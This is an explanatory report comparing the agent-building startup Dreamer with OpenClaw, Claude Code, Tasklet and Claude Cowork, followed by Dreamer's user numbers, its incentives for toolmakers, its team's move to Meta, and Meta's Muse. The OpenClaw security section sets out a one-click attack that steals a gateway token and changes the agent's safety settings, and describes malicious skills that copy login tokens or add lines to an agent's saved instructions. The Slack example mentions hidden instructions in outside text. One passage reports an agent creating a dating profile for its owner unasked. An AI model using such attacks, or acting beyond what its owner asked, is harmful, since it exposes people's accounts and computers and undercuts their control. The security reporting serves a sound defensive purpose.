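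Casey Newton had a worse experience with Moltbot, which he describes in Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*. He connected it to his email, calendar and notes in about ten minutes, then spent a week trying to build a personal morning briefing. The briefing broke in ways that persuaded him to uninstall the software. Briefings were among the most common things people made on Dreamer too, so it would be useful to know whether one built with Sidekick would have lasted longer for Newton.

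Free software could also be expensive to use. Viticci had used 180 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. He told Gruber (2026) that they had cost around $560, or about $3.11 per million. The model had read most of these tokens rather than written them. This is normal for agents, because the model rereads its instructions and the work so far at every step. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens at each of 20 steps reads a million tokens to finish one job.

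### OpenClaw's security problems

An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer can do a lot of damage. Two days after Dreamer's beta opened, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advised people not to run OpenClaw on an ordinary home or work computer. It said that anyone who needed to try it should use a separate machine or a virtual machine, with new accounts and no sensitive data. This advice is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's purpose, since an assistant that can't see its owner's real inbox or calendar can't help with much.

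Microsoft sells the security products that its article recommends, but the danger was not just a sales pitch. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over OpenClaw after one click. The attack used OpenClaw's control page, which the owner opens in a browser, and its gateway, the program that connects the agent to messages and tools:

1. The owner clicks a link that opens the control page and gives it the address of the attacker's server.
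2. The page connects to that address without checking it, and sends a stored token that works like a password for the gateway.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's gateway and changes its safety settings.
4. The attacker can now run commands on the owner's computer.

Limiting the gateway to connections from the same computer did not prevent this, because the owner's browser made the connection. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the details became public. Each owner still had to install the new version, whereas a hosted service such as Dreamer could fix a fault for all its users at once.

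Skills were another route for attackers. An OpenClaw skill can include code, and people find skills in a public catalogue called ClawHub. Tenable's *Agentic AI security* reports that the security firm Koi identified a few hundred malicious ones there. Microsoft describes a possible attack in which someone installs a skill that looks useful, and it copies the login tokens stored on the computer or adds a line to the agent's saved instructions. The attacker can then use the tokens to enter the owner's accounts through the normal connections, where the activity looks like the agent's everyday work. Deleting the skill doesn't cancel the stolen tokens or remove the added instructions.

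Dreamer reviewed outside developers' tools before publishing them, which should have stopped the crudest malware. It also received far fewer submissions than a fast-growing open catalogue like ClawHub, so its reviewers had less to check.

OpenClaw's developers were frank about the limits of their design. The 26 February version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) assumes that each gateway serves one trusted person. Newer documentation says that commands run without approval by default and that no setup is "perfectly secure". The developers don't normally treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a barrier such as a login or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because every agent that reads outside text has the same weakness, but it leaves owners to set up the barriers themselves.

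Sometimes an agent caused trouble without an attacker being involved. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join websites made for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked for this, but his instruction was broad enough to allow it.

Newton concluded in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* that OpenClaw was unsafe without serious technical expertise and supervision. One of OpenClaw's maintainers gave a similar warning to anybody who couldn't use a command line. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also pointed to OpenClaw's limited built-in security, but it drew on the experience of companies including Microsoft, so its assessment is only partly independent.

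The list of known faults doesn't prove that Dreamer's code was better, because anyone could search OpenClaw's code for mistakes, and many people did, while only Dreamer's staff and suppliers could examine most of Dreamer's. The difference in design is better evidence. A faulty Dreamer agent ran on the company's servers, away from the files on its owner's laptop, but OpenClaw normally ran on a real computer with whatever access its owner gave it.

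OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, was easier to install, but its sandbox was still off by default. Microsoft had also changed its approach by May, when it was testing its own desktop product based on OpenClaw.

### Claude Code and other coding tools

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2026 most people used it by typing requests in a terminal, and it wrote and changed files on their computer. A programmer could use it to build almost any software, in any language, and put it on any server.

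That freedom left the user with a lot of work. In one evening, Claude Code can write a recipe manager that also works on a phone, and it can help set up the hosting and other services that Dreamer supplied ready-made. But the user still has to create the accounts, pay the bills and notice when the server stops.

Newton also found that Claude Code forgot much of what happened in earlier sessions, so he had to keep reminding it. This was why OpenClaw's daily notes appealed to him. Sidekick's memory addressed the same problem for people who would never think to write such notes.

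Ben grouped Claude Code with Cursor, Replit and Droid and called them all "still pretty technical". This is a little unfair to Replit, which also hosts the apps its users make. The description seems right for Claude Code, and it fits what Singleton said about his sister.

Programmers could download a Dreamer agent's code and edit it with Claude Code on their own machines. For people who didn't program, the companies behind coding tools were becoming more direct competitors to Dreamer. OpenAI's Codex had more than two million weekly users by March 2026, and OpenAI was beginning to present it as an agent for work beyond software. The rise in Vals AI's scores suggests that these tools could also use much stronger models by December.

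### Tasklet

Tasklet was closer to Dreamer because users described what they wanted and installed nothing. The team behind the email app Shortwave launched it in October 2025 to automate business work. Tasklet (2025) promised connections to thousands of business applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, and said its agents could also use any MCP server or call a web service directly. The Neuron reported that Tasklet added 32 connections in the week Dreamer opened, and gave the example of a user asking it to match Stripe payments with expenses every Monday.

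Sidekick would have written a program for that job, with ordinary code for the matching and perhaps a model for the doubtful cases. Tasklet's agent works through the job itself each time. On Product Hunt, Tasklet presents this as an advantage over "rigid if-this-then-that rules", and a model can often handle a renamed column that would break a fixed program.

Tasklet's chief executive, Andrew Lee, was relying on models to keep improving. The Cognitive Revolution's *Always Bet on the Models*, an interview with him, describes reliability and cost as the main difficulties with this approach. Kira (2026) describes the cost problem in *Tasklet AI review 2026*, published on another AI company's blog. Tasklet charges in credits, and the same job can use different amounts on different days. Kira also complains that Tasklet publishes no price per task and that unused credits expire. A competitor has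 reasons to look for faults, but varying bills are to be expected when a model must work out the steps again on every run.

Tasklet's agents also had a chat window, while Dreamer's had their own screens. A chat window is fine for matching payments, where the user only wants to hear about the exceptions. It would have suited Singleton's ski trip less well, because his friends wanted to open a page, check the lifts and enter what they had spent.

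*Tasklet*, a page in the startup investor Y Combinator's directory, calls Tasklet a "cloud agent OS". Dreamer's founders also compared their service to an operating system. In April 2026 Tasklet raised $20 million at a valuation of $175 million, according to the research firm Sacra. The investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, where Singleton had been chief technology officer.

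### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork was Anthropic's version of Claude Code for people who don't program. It ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could read, edit and organise files, and connect to services such as Slack. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks* reported that all paying Claude users could try it as a research preview.

Around the time Dreamer's beta opened, Anthropic let Cowork users schedule tasks. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* lists a morning briefing, a weekly spreadsheet update and a team presentation every Friday as examples. The user wrote the request once and chose how often it should run.

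Cowork mostly produced finished work, such as a document or a tidy folder. That made it simpler than Dreamer for a user who only wanted a presentation. A family that cooks from its own recipes needs a place to keep them, a shopping list that two people can change, and a screen that works in the kitchen. Cowork could store the recipes in a folder, but it was not meant to run an app for the household.

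Anthropic was also Dreamer's supplier. Through Cowork, it sold briefings and other background work directly to many of the people Dreamer hoped to attract. It could include this work in a subscription they already had, and it didn't have to pay another company for the models.

Cowork changed a lot during the year. At first, it ran scheduled tasks only while the computer was awake and the Claude app was open. It now runs them remotely, even when the computer is asleep, according to Anthropic's later help page, *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork*. Anthropic's *Assign tasks to Claude from anywhere in Cowork* describes a new version of Claude that combines Cowork with ordinary chat.

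### The five products in early 2026

The table describes the products as of February and March 2026, except for the Tasklet and Cowork prices, which are from later that year and may have been different when Dreamer opened.

| | Dreamer | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Tasklet | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Anyone | Technical enthusiasts | Programmers | People with repetitive office work | Office workers |
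| What the user got | Small apps, many with background jobs | One assistant that gained new skills | Code | Agents that repeated a job | Documents and other finished work |
| Where it ran | Dreamer's servers | The user's computer or a rented server | The user's computer | Tasklet's servers | The user's computer |
| Could creations work together? | Yes, through Sidekick | Yes, one agent used all the skills | Only if their code connected them | Through services they both used | Through shared files |
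| Control of access | Permission for each tool, with Sidekick between agents | Whatever the computer and its accounts allowed | Asked before edits and commands by default | The user connected each account | The user chose folders and services |
| Price | Some tools charged per use | Free, plus model fees | A paid Claude plan or model fees | Free, or $25, $100 or at least $250 a month | From $20 a month |
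| Could the user take the code away? | Yes, but it might still need Dreamer's services | Yes, all of it | Yes | No, the agent ran only on Tasklet | Finished files stayed with the user |

The prices are hard to compare because they cover different things. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* lists the cheapest plan at $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid yearly. Viticci's $560 would buy 28 months at the monthly rate, but the plan limits usage, and Cowork reaches those limits faster than chat does. For heavy use, Anthropic suggests plans at $100 or $200 a month.

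### A Slack summary at 7 a.m.

Suppose a manager wants to hear a summary of yesterday's Slack messages in her usual podcast app on the way to work. A podcast app follows a feed, a file on the web that lists each episode and the address of its recording. The software therefore has to read the right messages, summarize them, turn the summary into speech, and put the recording and the feed where her phone can reach them. None of the accounts of these products describes this exact job, but they describe most of its parts.

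On Dreamer, the manager would describe the summary she wants to Sidekick and name the channels she cares about. A time trigger would start the agent each morning. Ordinary code could select the messages from midnight to midnight in her time zone, a language model could write the script, and Dreamer's built-in speech tool could read it aloud. She would scan a QR code once to add the private podcast to her phone, as Singleton did with his briefing. She might save time by remixing Calendar Hero, which already made a daily podcast, and asking Sidekick to replace the calendar with Slack.

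It is unclear whether Dreamer could read old Slack messages. In Barra's launch demonstration, Sidekick posted an audio summary to Slack, but reading old messages requires a separate permission, and the demonstration doesn't show whether Dreamer's tool had it. If it did, a first version would have taken 10 to 15 minutes by Singleton's estimate. Otherwise, Sidekick should have told the manager that it needed another tool.

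With OpenClaw, the manager would start from something like Viticci's daily report, which drew on his calendar, notes and to-do list and came with an audio recording. OpenClaw set up the voice by reading instructions from the speech company ElevenLabs, asking Viticci for his login details and making three sample voices for him to choose from. She would also need to give OpenClaw access to the company's Slack, which an administrator might refuse, and leave a computer running overnight.

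Sending the recording as a Telegram message would be easy. Getting it into a podcast app would be harder, because she would have to publish a feed from a home computer or rent space online. OpenClaw could probably write the scripts, but she would have to understand enough to keep her colleagues' messages off the public web. Viticci enjoyed this kind of problem, and wrote that he had learned more about several networking and scheduling tools in a week than in almost two decades of tinkering.

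Tasklet would handle the written summary well. Its makers' examples include daily briefings from a calendar and inbox, and weekly team summaries posted to Slack. It ran in the cloud, so her laptop wouldn't need to be on. For the recording, she would need an account with a speech service, which Tasklet could call over the web, and somewhere to host the podcast feed. Many people would give up on the podcast and read the summary in an email instead.

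Claude Cowork was also good at the first half of the job. TechRadar mentions daily briefings based on earlier Slack messages and emails. In March, however, she would have gotten no briefing if her laptop was closed at 7 a.m. The later version runs remotely, but if she has told Claude always to ask before it uses Slack, the task may wait for her answer or finish without Slack. She may not be free to answer at that hour.

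Dreamer's advantage in this example comes mainly from the podcast. The team had already built the speech tool, the feed and the hosting because its users wanted them. A manager who preferred a one-page summary by email would have found much less difference between Dreamer, Tasklet and the later Cowork.

The agents also differ in risk, because Slack channels can contain text from outsiders, such as customers' emails that a program copies in, and that text could include hidden instructions. A Dreamer agent allowed only to read Slack and make recordings could do little with them, while an OpenClaw agent with its usual abilities could run commands and send messages. The owner could remove those abilities but would then need a second setup for her other jobs.

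She should also treat the podcast's address as a password, because private feeds often have no other protection.

### What Dreamer's users gained and gave up

Hosting was the most obvious thing Dreamer's users gained, but it couldn't have set Dreamer apart for long, because some companies were already offering it for OpenClaw. The newsletter in which Ben introduced Dreamer also listed Kimi Claw, a version of OpenClaw with cloud storage from the Chinese AI company behind the Kimi models, and Trustclaw, which added safer sign-in and an isolated place to run. A day later The Neuron listed Clam, a service that checks OpenClaw's messages for leaks and hidden instructions.

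Dreamer's app sharing was harder to copy. OpenClaw's documentation warns that if several people can message one agent, each of them can use all of its abilities. If Singleton had used OpenClaw for the ski trip, a friend who could tell his agent about a $40 grocery bill could also have asked it to look through his email. OpenClaw could have written a separate web page for the expenses, but someone would have had to host it and give each friend a way to sign in, both of which Dreamer handled.

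Dreamer users also gained from each other's work. Singleton told Latent Space that the gallery already held hundreds of agents. OpenClaw had a much larger community, and its users shared skills freely. But a skill is a set of instructions and code, and a beginner can't easily tell what it will do. A Dreamer agent was usually a working app with a screen, which a newcomer could try before asking for changes. Its exported functions also let the newcomer's other agents use it straight away.

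Dreamer's most immediate disadvantage was its waitlist. Newton read about OpenClaw, installed it and connected it to his accounts within minutes. People who read about Dreamer and applied might still have been waiting when its team left for Meta.

Dreamer's slow first build is less of a disadvantage than it looks, because Dreamer did more in that time. OpenClaw replaced Viticci's Zapier automation in five minutes, while Singleton quoted 10 to 15 minutes for a first build on Dreamer. But OpenClaw gave Viticci a short script with no interface, while Dreamer's Sidekick designed an interface, set up a database and tested the result. For a job as small as Viticci's, though, the user might not have wanted any of that.

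Users couldn't choose the coding agent inside Dreamer, and engineers had more reason to complain about this than beginners. An engineer who already paid for Claude Code or Codex, and was used to working with it, had to use Sidekick instead or move the code to a laptop and back. Beginners had no preferred agent, but they couldn't try a different one when Sidekick failed to fix a bug.

The greatest risk for Dreamer's users was relying on one young company. On 14 February, three days before Dreamer's beta opened, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and a foundation would look after OpenClaw. OpenClaw's users lost its lead developer's full attention, but the software stayed on their computers, and its open-source licence allowed anyone to continue developing it. Dreamer's users could download their code, but it might not have worked without the company's services.

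## How many people used Dreamer, how was it to earn money, and how did it end?

In a farewell post on 23 March, Dreamer's team wrote that thousands of people had used the beta to build thousands of agents. The company doesn't seem to have released a more exact count or published a subscription price. The whole team joined Meta on the day of the post, 34 days after the beta opened.

### Thousands of users, thousands of agents

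PYMNTS took both figures from the team's post. The Decoder attributes the number of users to Singleton, who announced the move on X, so both reports rely on the same people.

"Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000. If each person built at least one agent and the totals for people and agents were both below 10,000, the average was between one and five agents per person. The closer it was to five, the more it would suggest that most people kept finding uses for Dreamer rather than trying it once.

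The gallery held far fewer agents. Singleton told Latent Space in mid-March that the number was in the hundreds, so people probably kept most of what they built to themselves. That fits a product meant for private software. An agent that tracked a family's shopping list or a weekend's ski expenses could be valuable to its owner even though a stranger would have no use for it.

Hunted.space recorded 140 votes for Dreamer on Product Hunt, which is weak evidence of how many people used it. People could vote without having used Dreamer, and most of its users may never have visited Product Hunt. The votes suggest only that the launch made a modest impression on people who follow new software.

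The number of users also depended on how quickly the company let people in. Because the waitlist was long, a total in the thousands doesn't show how many people wanted to use Dreamer. The total may also leave out people like Singleton's friends, who used the ski app through a link and built nothing themselves.

Three more useful figures are missing: how many people used Dreamer in a typical week, how many were still using it a month after joining, and how many paid for anything. The second, called retention, matters especially here because some of Singleton's best examples were temporary. His ski app was no longer needed after the weekend, but it would still count as one of the thousands of agents. The total doesn't distinguish a user who built three such apps and never came back from one whose email agent ran every day.

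Five weeks is a short time to measure retention, since only people who joined in the first few days had used the beta for a month. The company may have had better figures from the alpha, but Ben's launch report included none.

The team may not have made such figures a priority. In Dreamer's *Community is a product decision* (2026), published six days before the Meta announcement, a staff member warned that early-stage data can be a way of "feeling busy" while avoiding the question of whether the product works for people. The whole team instead kept "friction logs" of what they found slow, confusing or broken when they used Dreamer themselves. They also talked to users on Discord and at events.

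This is a sensible way for 17 people to find faults, such as a confusing button. But a friction log doesn't measure how many users gave up because of a fault, and those users are the least likely to come to an event.

### Why almost everyone was a builder

The Neuron reported that almost every user in the alpha built agents, which surprised the founders. The beta would probably have produced a similar result, because the company moved likely builders to the front of the waitlist. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 2,500 places, and 2,000 of them want to build software while the rest would rather install something ready-made. If the company identifies all the builders and admits them first, they make up 80% of users but only 20% of applicants. In practice, screening mistakes would lower the 80% figure.

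The other routes into Dreamer favoured the same sort of person. In *Community is a product decision*, a staff member describes showing the product to 300 selected engineers in January, before the company announced it publicly. A few of them had joined the team by March. Online, the company looked for users where "builders already gather". The podcast listeners who could skip the waitlist were also mostly engineers, according to the host, Swyx.

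Dreamer also encouraged people to build after they joined. A new user's first conversation with Sidekick was partly about what to make. The founders didn't define what counted as building. If changing an agent from the gallery counted, someone who installed a weekend planner and asked for larger text was a builder.

The founders' observation is still some evidence that people without technical skills could build on Dreamer if they wanted to. The founders had expected even their early users to divide into developers and consumers, but Singleton said that many people who had previously needed an engineer were now building for themselves. To find out how many wanted to, the company could have admitted some applicants at random and counted how many built a second agent a month later.

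The result also affected how the company planned to make money. In an ordinary app store, a few developers sell to many customers. If nearly all users can make their own shopping list app, few will pay for someone else's. But most of them can't build a connection to a bank or a live sports feed, and Dreamer's first payments to outsiders were for those connections.

### Paying the people who built it

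Singleton liked a saying, which he thought came from Bill Gates, that a platform deserves the name only if the people using it create more value than the platform itself does. He wanted outside developers to earn money from Dreamer, and his company offered several incentives:

| Incentive | Who could benefit | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for tools | Anyone whose tool passed Dreamer's review | In proportion to how much agents used the tool |
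| Premium tools | Suppliers such as Parallel Web Systems | A charge for each use, after a free trial |
| Builders in residence | A small number of creative builders | Paid work alongside Dreamer's team |
| Tool prize | The maker of the best tool added by 15 April | $10,000 |
| Payment for agents | People who published agents | Dreamer was still considering how to do it |

The prize was meant for people who write MCP servers. The staff member who described it thought many of the best servers came from people who wrote them "purely for the love of it" and had little to keep them going.

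Singleton modeled the residency on artists in residence and on Lego, which employs "master builders" to make impressive models. Dreamer would let applicants in quickly and ask them to build an agent, then pay the most creative applicants to make more. If a resident needed a part that Dreamer lacked, the team would build it.

Parallel's web research tool was expensive to run, so users paid each time they used it, which covered the supplier's costs. It is less clear who would have paid for an ordinary tool such as Ski Bum. Singleton promised its makers a payment based on usage but didn't mention charging users. The money would have had to come from subscriptions, other charges or Dreamer's investors.

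He also didn't give a rate or explain how Dreamer would measure usage. An agent that checks the news every hour makes 720 calls in a 30-day month, while a ski app might make 20 calls over a weekend that matters far more to its users. If Dreamer counted every call, the news tool would earn 36 times as much, and toolmakers would have a reason to encourage unnecessary calls. Counting the people who use a tool would avoid this, but a toolmaker would earn the same from someone whose agent made one call as from someone whose agent made a thousand, even though each call costs the toolmaker something.

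Sending the money was easy because Dreamer used Stripe Connect, a service from Singleton's former employer that lets online marketplaces pay their sellers. Singleton said the service was already a perfect fit for sales on Dreamer itself.

Letting agents spend money elsewhere, for example to buy a birthday present, was harder because there were several competing technical standards for such purchases. He compared this to the mid-1990s internet, when the web was one of several ways to publish information, alongside older systems such as Gopher. Dreamer would let toolmakers use any of the payment standards, and would build in deeper support once one or two became dominant.

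### The missing subscription price

Singleton didn't give Latent Space a subscription price, and PYMNTS, The Decoder and The Neuron don't mention one. There are no public figures for paying customers or revenue. The prices of rival products don't help much, because Dreamer's costs depended on what people built.

Dreamer had made pricing harder by hiding the technical work from users. They didn't need their own account with a model provider, so providers billed Dreamer for the model calls users' agents made. Background agents also kept making calls when their owners were asleep or had lost interest.

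A flat monthly fee is simple for customers but risky for a company with such costs. At an invented price of $20 a month, ten users would pay $200. If nine of them each cost $2 in model calls and servers and the tenth costs $60, the company spends $78. If five cost $60 each and the other five still cost $2, it spends $310 and loses money. Dreamer's preference for enthusiastic builders brought in ideas and feedback, but it probably also brought in more of the expensive users.

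Charging by use solves this problem but makes costs hard to predict. A parent can't know how many model calls a school-email agent will make, and may switch it off to be safe. Swyx raised this tension in the interview. He said AI companies were moving from charging per person to charging for usage, and ended up inventing their own currencies, like the Robux that players buy on the game platform Roblox. Singleton seemed not to have settled the question, replying that it was "kind of like the wild west" and that many outcomes were possible.

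Dreamer probably had time to settle it. The company had raised $56 million 16 months earlier, and even at a high estimate of $500,000 per employee, a team of 17 would cost $8.5 million a year. Dreamer didn't disclose what it spent on servers and model calls, but a shortage of cash is still an unlikely reason for the team's departure.

### The move to Meta

The end came soon after people heard about the incentives. Latent Space's *[AINews] Dreamer joins Meta Superintelligence Labs* dates the recording of the interview to barely 11 days before the team's move to Meta was announced, or around 12 March. In the interview, Singleton revealed the payments for toolmakers and launched the residency. A Dreamer staff member was still inviting entries for the prize on 17 March. The podcast came out on 20 March, and the move was announced three days later.

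The founders knew some of Meta's leaders before joining the company. Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, had invested in Dreamer's first round. According to the team's post, the founders also showed the product to Mark Zuckerberg and Nat Friedman, another Meta executive, earlier in 2026. They did not disclose when negotiations began. Singleton may have recorded the interview before there was a deal, or been unable to mention one.

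Wang announced the hiring in an internal post on the morning of 23 March. All three founders and their staff would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group Wang led, to work on agents.

Early and later reports differed on what else Meta received. Stocktwits' *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push*, relying on Bloomberg and its unnamed source, reported that the deal did not include Dreamer's technology. Bloomberg revised its story, *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026), during the day, as the number at the end of the headline indicates. In the version The Star reprinted as *Meta hires Dreamer's founders in latest bet* (2026), a person familiar with the matter described a non-exclusive licence for Meta to use the technology.

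The later version is almost certainly right, because Dreamer's post confirmed that it was licensing its technology to Meta. The first report may have come from mistaking this license for a purchase.

The licence Dreamer granted was non-exclusive, and according to Bloomberg's source, the company remained a separate legal entity. In theory, it could have licensed the same software to another company or hired new staff, but everyone who understood the software now worked for Meta.

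SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026) calls the deal an acqui-hire, the usual term for when a company takes on a startup's staff without buying the startup outright. The Decoder thought Meta had probably chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, since competition authorities may look less closely at a hiring and a licence than at a purchase. Neither company confirmed this guess.

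The price is unknown. The same source told Bloomberg that Dreamer's backers would get back more than they had invested. That gain could be small or very large, so it doesn't show whether Meta valued the company near the $500 million reported in 2024. Wang had an interest on both sides, as an investor in Dreamer and as head of the group that hired its team. The Star doesn't report how much Wang had invested or whether Wang helped set the terms.

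### Why the team left

The team said it was joining Meta because it could pursue the same goal faster there. Singleton wrote that he and Zuckerberg both wanted billions of people to have the power to create software. Barra added that he was happy to be rejoining old friends.

Reaching billions of people was difficult for Dreamer, which had a waitlist and perhaps a few thousand users. Meta could put a new product in front of everyone who used WhatsApp or Instagram. Latent Space, whose hosts admired Dreamer, wrote that building any consumer AI business was always going to be "a long slog" and that Meta's help with distribution was valuable.

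On the day of the announcement, Nikesh Arora, an early backer who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the biggest challenge for an AI startup was "shifting sands". He was talking about startups in general and didn't say that this was why the founders had accepted Meta's offer. Dreamer itself had already changed its main audience from developers to consumers, and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, was selling a competing product.

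Meta had agreed in December 2025 to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, which made AI agents, and in March it bought Moltbook, a social network for agents. The Decoder saw the Dreamer deal as part of Meta's attempt to catch up and thought Meta wanted the people more than the technology. The latter seems likely, because licensing the technology would not have required Meta to hire the whole team.

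### What happened to users' agents and data?

PYMNTS's report on the farewell post covers the beta's results, the licence and the team's plans at Meta, but not what would happen to accounts, stored data, the prize or payments to toolmakers. No public closing date or instructions for users have been found, so it is unclear how long the agents kept running after 23 March.

Dreamer remained a legal entity, but that does not show whether its agents kept running. They needed servers, model calls and someone to repair broken tools, and a company can exist with no staff and no working product.

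Meta also hired the team behind Gizmo, an app for creating small interactive posts, that month, but Gizmo stayed open for about five months afterward. It closed in August, on the day Meta released Gizmo's successor, Pocket, across the United States, according to The Next Web's *Meta launched Pocket in the US* (2026). Dreamer's team could have made a similar arrangement, but there is no evidence that it did.

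Permission to use a company's software doesn't by itself include permission to take its customers' records. No report of the deal mentions a transfer of emails, calendars or Sidekick's memories to Meta, but there is also no public confirmation that Dreamer deleted them. A careful user would have removed Dreamer's access in the settings of their Google account and any other connected service, which prevents new access but doesn't erase copies already in an agent's database.

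The deadline for the $10,000 prize was 23 days after the team joined Meta. No winner seems to have been announced publicly, and neither the company nor its staff appears to have said whether the contest went ahead. It is also unclear whether the builders in residence programme, which had been public for three days, went ahead. Toolmakers who had already earned money could still have claimed it from Dreamer, since the company continued to exist, but there is no record of how many had earned anything.

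### Meta's own personal agent

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, less than six months after hiring Dreamer's team. Users message it as they would a person, in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and work towards longer goals after the user has closed the app.

Like Sidekick, Muse can be named by its users, who also choose how it communicates. It remembers facts about them and makes suggestions without being asked. Its permissions are more detailed than those Singleton described for Dreamer. For example, a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any.

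The main difference is that Sidekick built apps, which people could keep, share and change, while Meta presents Muse primarily as an assistant that does the work itself. Someone planning a dinner party can have Muse suggest a menu and remember who doesn't eat meat, whereas a Dreamer user might have built a party planner and shared it with friends.

There is little evidence that Muse is Dreamer under a new name. At least one of Dreamer's founders was involved with Muse, since Singleton, by then a Meta vice president, described its security to the press. Meta's announcement doesn't mention Dreamer or its technology. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, traces Muse to an internal project called Hatch and wonders what Meta had learned from Manus, whose purchase China blocked. Meta had a licence to use Dreamer's code and may have used it, but no source reports that it did.

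Meta offered Muse with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users, and that subscriptions from heavy users would help cover computing costs. Muse carried no advertising. Reece's *Muse's mission* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's longer-term plan to make a profit "by taking a small fee from transactions".

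That plan needs a very large number of purchases. At a hypothetical fee of 1%, a user would have to spend $2,000 a month through Muse to bring in as much as one $20 monthly subscription. Meta has the money to wait while people decide whether to trust an agent with their shopping. Dreamer, with its $56 million, would have had to find paying customers much sooner.
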